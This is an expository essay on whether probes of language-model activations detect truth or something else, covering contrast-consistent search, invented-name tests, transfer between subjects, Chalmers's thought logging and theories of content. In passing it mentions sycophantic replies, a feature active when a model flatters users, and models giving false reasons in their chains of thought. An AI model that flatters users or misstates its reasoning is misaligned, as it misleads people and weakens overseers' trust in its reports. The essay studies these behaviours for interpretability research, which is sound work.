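A truth probe can score well without detecting truth, because in most test sets other properties separate the true statements from the false ones almost as well. The true statements may also be the ones that the model's stored information supports, that people often write, or that have a particular wording. If a model has learned the right country for 980 of the 1,000 cities in a test, a probe that detects what the model has learned is 98 per cent accurate. Only the statements about the other 20 cities can distinguish it from a probe that detects truth.

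The table compares four such properties on statements where they differ. The hypothetical model has learned the facts about the brain but also one error, that the French village of Plurien is in Belgium.

| Statement | True | Supported by what the model has learned | Often written | Contains no "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| People use only a tenth of their brains. | no | no | yes | yes |
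| Plurien is in Belgium. | no | yes | no | yes |
| Mâcon is not in Spain. | yes | yes | no | no |

Any two columns differ in at least one row, so if a probe tracks one of the four properties exactly, its outputs on these statements would show which one. Researchers can also include cases where the properties differ in the training set. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes to detect sycophantic replies, which agree with a user's false claim. In 29 per cent of their non-sycophantic examples, the reply agrees with a user who is right, and a probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify these.

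### Searching for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to work even where people can't tell which answers are true. CCS uses no labels and relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

The method turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and collects the model's activation vector for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't succeed by detecting the last word. The probe then turns each vector into a number between 0 and 1: p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to make the average of this loss over all pairs as small as possible:

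(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (min(p⁺, p⁻))².

The first term is 0 when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither number is close to 0. Giving every text 0 would make the second term 0 but the first term 1. The whole loss is 0 only if one number is 1 and the other is 0.

The loss encodes only Tarski's clause for negation, applied to one pair at a time. Any property that belongs to exactly one text in each pair therefore satisfies it perfectly. Falsity is such a property. Another is the property that belongs to the "Yes" text if the question has an even number of letters and to the "No" text if it has an odd number.

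Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by detecting any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is (h − h)² = 0, and the second is 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. We can reverse a probe's answers to any questions we choose by replacing both of its numbers for each one with 1 minus their value, and the loss stays the same.

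The second theorem requires a symmetrical version of the loss, because the original tends to be slightly lower when the probabilities are lower. A pair with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 has a loss of 0.05, but subtracting each probability from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which have a loss of 0.02. The original loss can therefore be lower for a probe for falsity than for the matching probe for truth.

Burns and colleagues knew that their loss does not determine which side means "Yes". They reported the higher of the two possible accuracies and suggested that conjunctions could, in principle, identify the "Yes" side. A conjunction is false if either half is, so a probe for falsity would respond to a conjunction whenever it responded to either half.

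Conjunctions would not exclude the other rivals, though. However many composition clauses a method adds to its loss, they can't determine the base clauses. We can assign any truth values to the simple statements and use Tarski's clauses to extend them to all the compounds, and the result will obey every clause for "not", "and" and "or". For example, "true according to Alice" passes this test as well as "true" does, provided that Alice has a consistent view on everything.

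In practice, CCS did better than this might suggest. Its accuracy averaged 71.2 per cent across ten datasets and the five models that had not trained on most of them. The models' own answers, adjusted for a bias towards one option, averaged 67.2 per cent, and logistic regression with labels averaged 83.7 per cent. But the negation clause seems to have contributed little. A simpler method, which takes the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most, scored 70.1 per cent without using the loss.

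Burns and colleagues also placed wrongly answered questions before the test question, to see whether CCS would become less accurate when the model's answers did. This misled only UnifiedQA much. The accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, since they saw similar behaviour when the earlier answers were correct. The result is therefore uncertain evidence that CCS tracks what the model has learned rather than what it writes.

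The two theorems prove that probes for arbitrary features exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and two other methods that use no labels did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The other two methods classified the random word with high accuracy, and CCS did so perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's starting weights.

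In a second experiment, the prompt included a random opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and all three methods predicted the opinion. A third experiment left the opinion implicit. The prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's answer for company texts, while the other two methods usually gave the right topic. Logistic regression trained on labels still worked well in all these settings, so the activations still encoded the correct answer, but it was not the most prominent feature.

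These experiments show that consistency under negation is not enough to find truth. They don't establish that the model represents Alice's opinion because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the second result would be the same if the probe only detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions. Fabien Roger built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to CCS's unstated assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference between the two texts after the one removed by subtracting the averages. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem, because features that represent the beliefs of many people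 and groups are useful for predicting internet text, and those beliefs can be consistent too.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most probes have only two classes, so they label every statement true or false, even if the model has no information about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) adds a third class, "neither". A statement is true for a model if the model's stored information gives it at least a certain probability, false if that information gives its negation at least a certain probability, and neither otherwise. The class depends on what the model has learned rather than on what is true, so "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false, would be neither for a model whose training text never mentioned Bissau.

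They invented names to create statements that no model could have information about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 models, with about 3 to 14 billion weights, on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The two-class probes could classify a statement as neither true nor false when the result was uncertain, but the probes still often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. A confident "true" from such a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about the subject.

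Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own method trains three probes, each separating one class from the other two. It did better, including on subjects outside its training data. They conclude that truth and falsehood do not lie on a single axis, because the directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. The pair had an effective rank of 1.93, where exact opposites would score 1 and directions of equal length at right angles would score 2.

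However, the third class could produce this result by itself. Suppose the average vectors are (1, 0) for true statements, (−1, 0) for false ones and (0, 3) for invented ones, so that the first entry tracks truth and the second tracks unfamiliar names. Subtracting the midpoint of the other two averages from the true average gives (1.5, −1.5), and doing the same for the false average gives (−1.5, −1.5). These two directions are at right angles, even though the true and false averages are exact opposites. The study used a different kind of probe, but the same explanation could apply. Its results rule out a single score that sorts all three classes, but they allow for one axis for truth and another for familiarity.

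Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also moved the activations for unfinished statements along each probe's direction. They measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than the probability of a random ending. The standardised effect was 0.44 for their "true" direction, 0.41 for the two-component classifier of Bürger and colleagues and 0.16 for the difference of means. The first two directions therefore considerably influence what the model writes. But a direction that tracks how often something is written might have the same influence, since the correct country is usually also the most common next word.

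Researchers can get statements that are neither true nor false by inventing names or by using fiction. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked how far a probe's boundary moves when a researcher changes which statements count as true. A model has representational stability if the boundary moves little. The expanded study, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), covers 21 models and the same three subjects.

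The researchers first trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, including invented and fictional ones such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They then relabelled one group of invented or fictional statements as true, retrained the probe and counted retractions, which are true test statements that the first probe classified as true and the second did not. In a version without probes, they put 100 statements from the relabelled group in the prompt, then asked the model whether the test statement was true, false or neither.

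| Subject | Probe, any relabelled group | Answers, after invented statements | Answers, after fictional statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | below 0.02 | 0.51–0.53 | 0.17–0.27 |
| Word meanings | below 0.08 | 0.49–0.67 | 0.29–0.34 |

The figures are medians across the models, and the ranges cover two groups of each kind. For medicines, the probes' retraction rate stayed below 0.04.

Invented statements changed the answers more than fictional ones did, which Dies and colleagues attribute to familiarity. The low rates for probes are weaker evidence about truth, because the second training set still labels every true statement as true. A probe that detects any property that clearly distinguishes these statements would therefore still classify them as true. The two columns for answers also measure something different from the first column, because the added statements change the model's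 activations, while relabelling changes only the probe.

The fictional statements could help show whether a probe detects truth or what people often write, since Bikini Bottom has a well-known location but isn't real. One could train a probe only on ordinary true and false statements and then test it on established facts of fiction. Retraction rates can't replace this test because they measure only what happens to true statements.

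### Earlier sentences and unusual wording

"Lyon is in Germany" is false whatever text precedes it, but it follows from "Every city on this list is in Germany, and Lyon is on the list". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) uses such cases to separate truth from what the preceding text supports. The study applied three probing methods to four language models and compared the scores the probes gave a statement after supporting, contradicting and irrelevant premises.

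The scores responded to supporting and contradicting premises, so these probes don't simply detect whether a statement is true of the world. They don't detect exactly what the text supports either, because irrelevant premises also had a sizeable effect. When the researchers moved a premise's activations along the probe's direction, the scores of related statements moved too, which is evidence that the model uses the direction when it relates one sentence to another. A truth definition for these activations would need to state which text comes before the sentence, much as Field wanted clauses for particular utterances.

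Another way to test a truth probe is to reword statements, which should not change their truth value. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typing errors, changed the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and reversed their labels. For each version, they calculated the average perplexity, which is high when a model gives the words a low probability. In the OLMo models, whose training text is public, perplexity closely matched how rarely the phrases occurred in that text.

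Unlike most tests of probes, this one trained a new probe on each version, so a failure can't be due to a probe that learned the wrong direction from ordinary wording. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the original statements of Azaria and Mitchell, a linear probe, a small neural network and the model's own answers all had an AUROC of at least 0.96. All three scores fell as perplexity rose, with standardised slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the small network and −0.64 for the answers. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the small network's slope was −1.76. The decline remained when the test included only questions that the model had answered correctly.

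Neither truth nor what a model has learned about Lyon depends on word order. If probes detected either directly, and the model understood every version, the lines would be flat. We would expect the decline if the probes relied partly on how familiar a text is, or if the model failed to understand the altered text. A typing error in a town's name can make the statement about a different town or about none, and the model then can't connect it with what it has learned. Haller and colleagues interpret the decline as brittle knowledge, but their tests do not distinguish brittle knowledge from a failure to understand the text.

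### From one subject to another

A probe that has learned a quirk of statements about cities should fail on statements about other subjects. Researchers have therefore relied heavily on transfer between subjects as a test, with mixed results. Haller and colleagues cite Azizian and colleagues (2025) among several groups whose probes failed to transfer to other datasets or tasks. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) considered the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, which holds that truth directions range from general to specific to a single domain.

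Two probes can have very different directions and still share a general component. Suppose the average difference in activations between true and false statements is G + C for cities and G + M for medicines, where G, C and M are at right angles, G has length 1 and the other two have length 2. The cosine of the angle between the two differences is then 1/5, so they are nearly at right angles. But (G + C) · (G + M) = |G|² = 1, which is positive, so a probe that uses the cities difference as its direction still scores true statements about medicines higher on average than false ones. Whether it ranks them reliably depends on how much the activations vary for other reasons. A large angle therefore does not establish that two probes detect different properties, nor does a failed transfer establish that the model has no general direction.

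A probe could also transfer successfully because the wording of the statements reveals the answers. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this on the datasets of Marks and Tegmark by training classifiers on short sequences of letters and words from the statements, without a language model, so that they could learn only from the wording. Within most of the datasets, these classifiers performed close to chance. But they were 97 to 99 per cent accurate on comparisons of two numbers, where the number words reveal the answer. A high score for a probe trained and tested on these comparisons is therefore not evidence that it detects anything beyond wording.

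Garg then trained the classifiers on one dataset, tested them on another, and compared their accuracy with the published accuracy of probes for Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| cities, affirmative and negated | negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
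| cities, affirmative | cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "larger than" | "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows support the published claim of transfer. In the first, Garg's text classifier, which uses only the wording, falls 0.51 short of perfect accuracy, and the probes make up 0.48 of that 0.51, or 94 per cent. A stronger text classifier might do better than Garg's, but it would have to find something in the wording of number comparisons that also identifies correct translations.

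In the last row, the text classifier gets every statement wrong. The pairs of number words that make "larger than" true make "smaller than" false, so the pattern it learned from the first set is exactly reversed in the second. The 13B probe does almost as badly. It may have learned the same pattern from the number words, or it may respond to whether the first number is larger, regardless of which comparison the statement makes. The third row has a similar reversal, and there the 70B probe does about as badly as the text classifier.

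The second row also counts against the idea that the probes detect what people often write. If true negated translations are less probable than false ones, as Marks and Tegmark found for negated statements about cities, a probe for probable text would get most of them wrong, but these probes classify at least 96 per cent correctly. The first row doesn't exclude this explanation, because correct translations are also more common in print than incorrect ones.

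The remaining candidates are truth and what the model has learned, and the transfer results can't distinguish them. Both apply to every subject, and a model that has learned simple translations and the locations of large cities will rarely be wrong about them. The two properties differ only where the model is mistaken. In the trivia test by Bao and colleagues, a probe accepted about 65 per cent of the model's own incorrect answers. A perfect probe for truth would have accepted none of these, while a probe for what the model had learned could have accepted many. We can't calculate how many, because some of the answers were probably guesses that the model's stored information did not support. To identify those guesses, we would need a separate way to establish what a model has learned, and Farquhar and colleagues observe that nobody has a well-defined procedure for that.

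## Assigning propositions to internal states

A truth probe classifies statements that a researcher has written. It doesn't identify the propositions a model is working with when nobody supplies a statement, and it doesn't identify goals. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposed a more ambitious project that he calls thought logging. A program with access to a system's internal states would keep a running record of the propositions that the system believes, wants or finds probable. A complete log would come close to a truth theory for the whole system, because it would assign a proposition to every state that has one.

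### From log entries to T-sentences

In Chalmers's example, a chess program has the goal of winning. It judges, with a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) of 0.8, that it will win if it moves its queen to f8. It then adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. The log records each of these steps.

Chalmers took the format for entries from the philosopher David Lewis. Each entry gives the attitude, its strength, the time, and a sentence that expresses the proposition in some context. In 1974 Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, desires and means. Davidson had posed a similar problem a year earlier but gave the interpreter only facts about behaviour. For a neural network, Chalmers would give the interpreter the weights, activations, inputs, outputs and training history, along with relevant facts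 about the surroundings.

No log could list every belief, since whoever believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording only occurrent attitudes, which are active at the time. A network would encode these in its activations, and its weights would encode dispositional attitudes, like the beliefs that people keep while asleep. The log must also distinguish between different attitudes with the same content. For example, a model could believe that the user's account is empty, suppose it for the sake of argument or be trying to bring it about.

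Suppose the log contains "At noon the model judges that Lyon is in France." The corresponding T-sentence is "State s is true if and only if Lyon is in France", where s is a state of the network. The entry doesn't imply the T-sentence, because it doesn't identify s. Chalmers describes an extension, mechanism logging, that would record the internal mechanism responsible for each attitude. We can derive the T-sentence if we add that information and the principle that a judgment with the content p is true if and only if p.

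The principle does not cover goals, which a system can fulfil but which are neither true nor false. They need their own clause, such as "a goal that p is fulfilled if and only if p". The chess program's judgment, "if I move my queen to f8, I will win", raises another problem because it is a conditional. If the program moves a rook instead, it is unclear what would make the judgment true.

A truth definition has to cover states that may never occur, so even a perfect log, which lists only states that have occurred, cannot serve as one. The procedure that produces the log is a better candidate, provided that someone can state it as a finite set of rules. To meet Tarski's demand on form, the rules would also have to replace "judges that" with conditions on weights, activations and their causes. Chalmers looks for such conditions in psychosemantics, the study of what gives mental states their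 contents. He says nobody has anything close to a complete theory, and he expects the work on thought logging to take decades.

Chalmers does not require contents to have the structure of a sentence. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings can be right or wrong, and he would specify its content as a spatial structure or a set of possible worlds. If W is the set of worlds that match the map, the map is true if and only if the actual world is in W. This has the form of a T-sentence as long as someone can specify W without a phrase like "match the map". Some contents may not be expressible in English, and logging them would require new notation.

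### How far existing methods get

Chalmers compared the methods researchers already use. One is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to find the layer that mattered most when a language model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After they changed that layer, the model answered "Rome" and advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The entry "the model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would fit only some of its behaviour.

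Standard probes need separate training for each proposition, so they can't detect propositions that researchers didn't anticipate. Feng and colleagues partly overcame this in 2024. For texts about where people live, one of their probes detects names in the activations and another detects countries. A third matches names to countries, using the fact that the vectors of a matching pair share values in one part of activation space. The output is a list of propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Like the truth definition for Smolensky's matrices, the method needs only an entry for each word and one rule for combining them. The rule also avoids the confusion that Fodor and Pylyshyn found in sets of features. The propositions must still follow a pattern that the researchers chose.

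Sparse autoencoders do not require a list of propositions in advance. The largest one that Chalmers discusses divides the activations of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet into 34 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at once. Running it alongside the model would produce a log of active features, but the features "Golden Gate Bridge" and "large" do not by themselves form the proposition that the bridge is large. Just under half of the features seemed to have an interpretation, and Claude itself supplied the interpretations. Some features may not represent anything. For example, one is active when the model flatters the user, but a model can flatter people without having a concept of flattery.

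A chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working through a problem, already consists of sentences and may mention goals and probabilities. It would serve as a log if it matched the process that led to the answer. But Chalmers cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which models often gave false reasons for their answers. A chain of thought is also likely to omit many of the attitudes that a log should contain.

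### Four standards for a belief

Economists can pay people in a way that rewards honest reports of belief. Under the Brier score, someone who announces a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the statement is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person whose credence is 0.8 expects to earn 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84 dollars by announcing 0.8, but only 0.80 by announcing 1. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that a language model can't receive the money and may not want it. The paper proposes examining the model's activations instead, and sets four standards that an internal representation must meet, at least to some degree, to count as a belief.

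| Standard | Requirement | Evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | mostly right where the model should know the answer | Azaria and Mitchell's probes were accurate but failed on negations |
| coherence | consistent across rewordings and logical compounds | those probes and CCS gave unstable results when negation changed the wording |
| uniformity | readable in the same way for every subject | truth directions differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities |
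| use | guides what the model writes | Marks and Tegmark altered candidate truth directions to see whether the model's answers changed |

The accuracy standard requires true beliefs, although a model trained on misleading text could reasonably believe falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein chose truth because it is easier to test than reasonableness and because true beliefs would help explain why a model does well. Davidson and Lewis applied a similar principle of charity to people, in which an interpreter starts by assuming that a speaker is mostly right about obvious things. But the test can include only settled facts, and many of these are also easy to verify online, so accuracy alone can't distinguish being true from being easy to verify. Coherence can be tested on unsettled questions. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model can't believe both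 that it is and that it isn't.

Uniformity is a practical requirement. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but researchers could then read its beliefs only on subjects where they already knew the answers. Better methods could make this requirement easier to meet. For example, if researchers knew which layer to examine for each kind of compound sentence, they could apply one rule throughout. Poulis and colleagues have since found that probes at a single layer fail to transfer from short counts to long ones, so such a rule would have to cover many cases.

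To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If a researcher pushed the activation vector for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommended the newspaper, this would be evidence that it had been using the belief. But a model with the goal of getting its user wet would need the same true belief to recommend the apple. The test therefore depends on the model's goal, and researchers don't know enough about how models work to be sure what that is.

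In each of these tests, the researcher's sentence supplies the proposition. The standards can help researchers decide whether a state marks "Lyon is in France" as true, but they do not explain why a state has that content when no one has presented the sentence. They also apply at a single moment, while a log covers a period of time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be during a conversation.

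### Theories of content as base clauses

A theory of content could supply the base clause that Field found missing in Tarski, one that explains why a state stands for one thing and not another. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives an example from biology. Certain monkeys run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear a second and look down when they hear a third. The truth condition of a call is the circumstance in which the hearers' response is appropriate to their survival. Running into a tree is appropriate when there is a leopard about, so the first call is true if and only if there is a leopard about. This general clause mentions only calls, responses and survival, and it would apply to a new call without a separate clause for that call. It leaves the truth condition somewhat vague, because trees may also offer safety from other animals.

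*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that the activations of language models meet the conditions of the leading theories of content and so have truth conditions. Much of its evidence comes from Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello.

On informational accounts, a state represents what it carries information about. Fred Dretske's definition says that a state carries the information that p if the probability of p, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. Li and colleagues trained probes to identify from a model's activations whether each square of an Othello board was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. However, a state that carried information in Dretske's sense could never be false, because p would hold whenever the state occurred. Dretske therefore tied content to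 what a state indicates during a learning period. Other philosophers require only that the state make p more probable, but this gives a state too many contents. The vector for "Lyon is in France" also makes it more probable that the text is in English, that it is about Europe and that a French word will follow.

Jerry Fodor added that a representation must affect what the system does. A probe might work out the board by itself, as Allen's more complex chess observers may have done. To rule this out, Li and colleagues edited the activations to correspond to a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the model uses the board state. The example is favourable, though, because the moves completely determine the board, whereas a sentence about Lyon does not determine where Lyon is. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves compare the rules of Othello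 to a grammar, which allows some moves and forbids others.

On structural accounts, a system's states represent things only if the relations among the states mirror the relations among those things, as on a map. GPT-3, a model trained only on text, could match blues with numerical colour codes after receiving examples that were all reds. This suggests that its states for colour words are related somewhat as the colours are. But Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure may not determine what each state refers to. For example, four evenly spaced points in a row can be matched equally well to four evenly spaced railway stations starting from either end of the line.

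Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, adds that the model must exploit the correspondence. Its processing must respond to the relations among its states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match relations in the world. Some evidence for the first condition comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that when a model names Warsaw as the capital of Poland, certain layers add a particular vector. Adding the same vector while the model processed "China" led it to answer "Beijing". This worked for many other countries too, but the addition had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

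The second part is harder to establish because word statistics can have the same structure as the world. If "navy" and "turquoise" occur in similar contexts, a model could exploit that similarity without representing any colours. Williams proposes adjusting the activations to match either the world or the word statistics more closely, and comparing the effects on performance. This requires cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

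Chen and colleagues ran half of this experiment in 2023. They shifted two models' activations away from a city's true latitude and longitude, which made the models considerably worse at naming its country. Shifting the activations closer to the true position helped only slightly. They did not make the corresponding change for word statistics, so the models may have been relying on those.

### Word statistics, human beliefs or the world

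Judging a model's performance also requires a standard. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears of it, while a model continues to answer "Warsaw". Warsaw is no longer the capital, but it is still the most likely next word. Williams decides which standard applies by looking at what training reinforced. This follows teleological accounts of content, on which a state's content depends on the function for which natural selection or learning preserved it.

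Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. In later training, people rate the model's answers partly for honesty. Williams argues that naming the correct capital can therefore become part of the model's task. He adds that even a purely pre-trained model might represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the right answer and then change it.

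Goldstein and Levinstein think that training is close enough to natural selection for teleological accounts to apply. Training keeps weights that reduce error, much as selection keeps traits that help an animal survive. Training doesn't change the weights at random, but they see no reason why that should matter. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) also argue that at least some language models have internal representations with meanings of their own.

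Two works from 2026 draw the opposite conclusion from the models' history. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the activations of pre-trained models represent which words tend to occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs that people express in text and ratings. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that teleological accounts became credible as accounts of animals, whose ancestors had to find food and escape danger, whereas a language model has to produce suitable language and depends on human raters for its connection with the world.

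Comparing a model with a frog supports this challenge. Frogs snap at small black things that fly past, most of which are flies. Snapping helps a frog survive only when the thing is food, so frogs still do it because these things are usually food. Now suppose that a rater wrongly believes that the village of Plurien is in Belgium and rewards the model for saying so. Moving the village would not change the reward unless it changed the rater's belief. Training therefore selects for agreement with the rater, and the resulting T-sentence would be "s is true if and only if people believe that Plurien is in Belgium", which makes the model's state true even though Plurien is not in Belgium.

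In reply to a related objection, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that causal chains can be long. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes a model's activations. But the chain contains both cats and writing, and its length does not determine which the activations represent. A more promising reply is that some rewards do not depend on anyone's beliefs. When developers train a model to write code that must pass a set of tests, for example, a program assigns the reward based on what happens when the code runs. The challenge therefore seems weaker for a model's states about code than for its states about Plurien.

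Chalmers raises a further difficulty for any log based only on a network's internals. Many philosophers hold that what a person's word "water" refers to depends on which liquid is in their environment, even if nothing in their head would differ. If so, two identical networks in different surroundings could need different T-sentences. Chalmers suggests using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" when the program that writes the log lacks the relevant facts.

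### More than one log

Different logs might fit the same system equally well. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies this worry, which goes back to W. V. Quine, to thought logging. If incompatible sets of beliefs and desires satisfy every constraint on interpretation, a log depends partly on the interpreter's choices, and there may be no single correct log.

For example, suppose the chess program chooses the move with the highest expected value, and ignore draws. On the obvious interpretation, winning is worth 1 to the program, losing is worth 0, and its credence that the queen move wins is 0.8. The expected value of the move is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. On the perverse interpretation, winning is worth 0, losing is worth 1, and the program's credence that the queen move wins is 0.2. The expected value is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1, which is again 0.8. If we reverse the credences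 for every move in this way, the two interpretations predict the same choice in every position, even though the program has opposite goals in the two logs.

The accuracy standard favours the first log if the program usually wins after moves that it rates highly. Applying this standard adds a stricter constraint on interpretation, which is one of the two responses that the 2026 work describes. The constraint needs justification, because a program could, without contradiction, be trying to lose and always be wrong. The other response is to deny that attitudes are simply whatever the best interpretation assigns. On an informational account, the number 0.8 represents the chance of winning if it rose and fell with that chance during training, regardless of which interpretation makes the program look most reasonable.

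Chalmers notes that many theories now combine information (what causes a state) with use (what the state causes). Information works well for perception but less well for concepts like addition or democracy, while use is often compatible with several contents. Together they rule out more logs than either does alone. They would still have trouble distinguishing contents that coincided throughout training, such as "this move wins" and "this move wins against players like those in the training games".

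In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that each model has a unique underlying explanation, the computations it performs on its internal representations. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that it reproduces the model's activations at each layer, not just its output. This would rule out a log that credits the chess program with calculations it never made. But the two logs above can agree on every number in the program and differ only on whether 0.8 is the chance of winning or of losing. We can't choose between them by matching the numbers, for the same reason that a network's states couldn't rule out an arbitrary interpretation map.

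### Contents that are more or less accurate

All these replies assume that a theory of content should assign truth conditions. Cummins (2002) denied this in *Truth and Meaning*, a chapter with the same title as Davidson's article. He argued that a person needs some basic knowledge of elevators to understand the word "elevator", such as that they are small rooms that move up and down inside a building. An arbitrary mental symbol for elevators would contain none of this knowledge. A concept is therefore more like a small theory, and Tarski's clauses do not combine theories. Negating "x is a fish" gives a formula that everything except fish satisfies, but negating a theory of fish does not produce a theory of everything else.

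Cummins compared sentences with instructions for building a model village. Someone who follows instructions like "take an item from bin 3 and put it on square A7" ends up with houses, trees and ponds in the right places, although the instructions have no words for any of these. Sentences might cause thoughts in a similar way. If so, the truth condition of a sentence need not be the content of the thought it causes.

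He also held that maps, pictures and activation vectors are accurate to a greater or lesser degree, rather than true or false. He had once accepted the view, which Chalmers allows, that a picture's content is a set of possible worlds, but gave it up because pictures don't divide worlds neatly into those that match and those that don't. Accuracy also has several dimensions, so which of two representations is more accurate can depend on the measure. Lyon is at about 45.8 degrees north and 4.8 degrees east. Suppose one network's activations place it at the right latitude but 1.2 degrees too far east, while another network's activations place it at the right longitude but 0.9 degrees too far north. The second error is smaller in degrees, but the first is smaller in kilometres, at about 93 compared with 100, because a degree of longitude there covers less distance than a degree of latitude.

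This doesn't rule out an explicit definition. We could define the error of an activation vector as the distance in kilometres between Lyon and the place the vector assigns to it. Once we have specified how a vector assigns places to cities, that definition contains no semantic words, and it gives a condition for every such vector. But it would define accuracy rather than truth. Tarski's clause for negation would have nothing to apply to, because such a vector, like a map, can't represent merely that Lyon is not at 6 degrees east.

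Cummins's claim about combination partly reflected what researchers could do at the time. He wrote that nobody knew how a network could temporarily combine its knowledge of brown things with its knowledge of shoes when someone mentions a brown shoe. Feng and colleagues' method depends on a similar temporary combination of a name and a country. This is a very small part of what Cummins had in mind, since combining "Greg" with "Italy" requires no knowledge of Italy.

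### Checking an English rendering

A more direct way to write a log is to train a second language model to take activation vectors as input and describe them in English. Its descriptions could serve as the right-hand side of a T-sentence. Convention T requires that side to be a translation, so it isn't enough for a description to have the right truth value or sound plausible.

Researchers could test the describer on texts whose content they know. If the first model processes "Greg lives in Italy", the describer should report from the activations that Greg lives in Italy. But the describer may have recovered only the words of the text and added information from its own training. Given the vector for "Lyon is in Germany", for instance, it might report that the first model treats the statement as false because the describer has learned that Lyon is in France. To rule this out, a researcher could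 train the first model, but not the describer, to place an invented village in Belgium. If the describer then gives Belgium as the location when it receives only the vector for the village's name, it must have obtained that information from the vector.

Another test is to have a third model rebuild the vector from the description. If the new vector is close to the original, the description has preserved most of the information, but it may still be a wrong translation. If the describing and rebuilding models are trained together, they could learn to use "French" for "capital" and "capital" for "French", and the reconstruction would be just as good. Training the rebuilding model separately, on descriptions that people have written, would make such a private code less likely.

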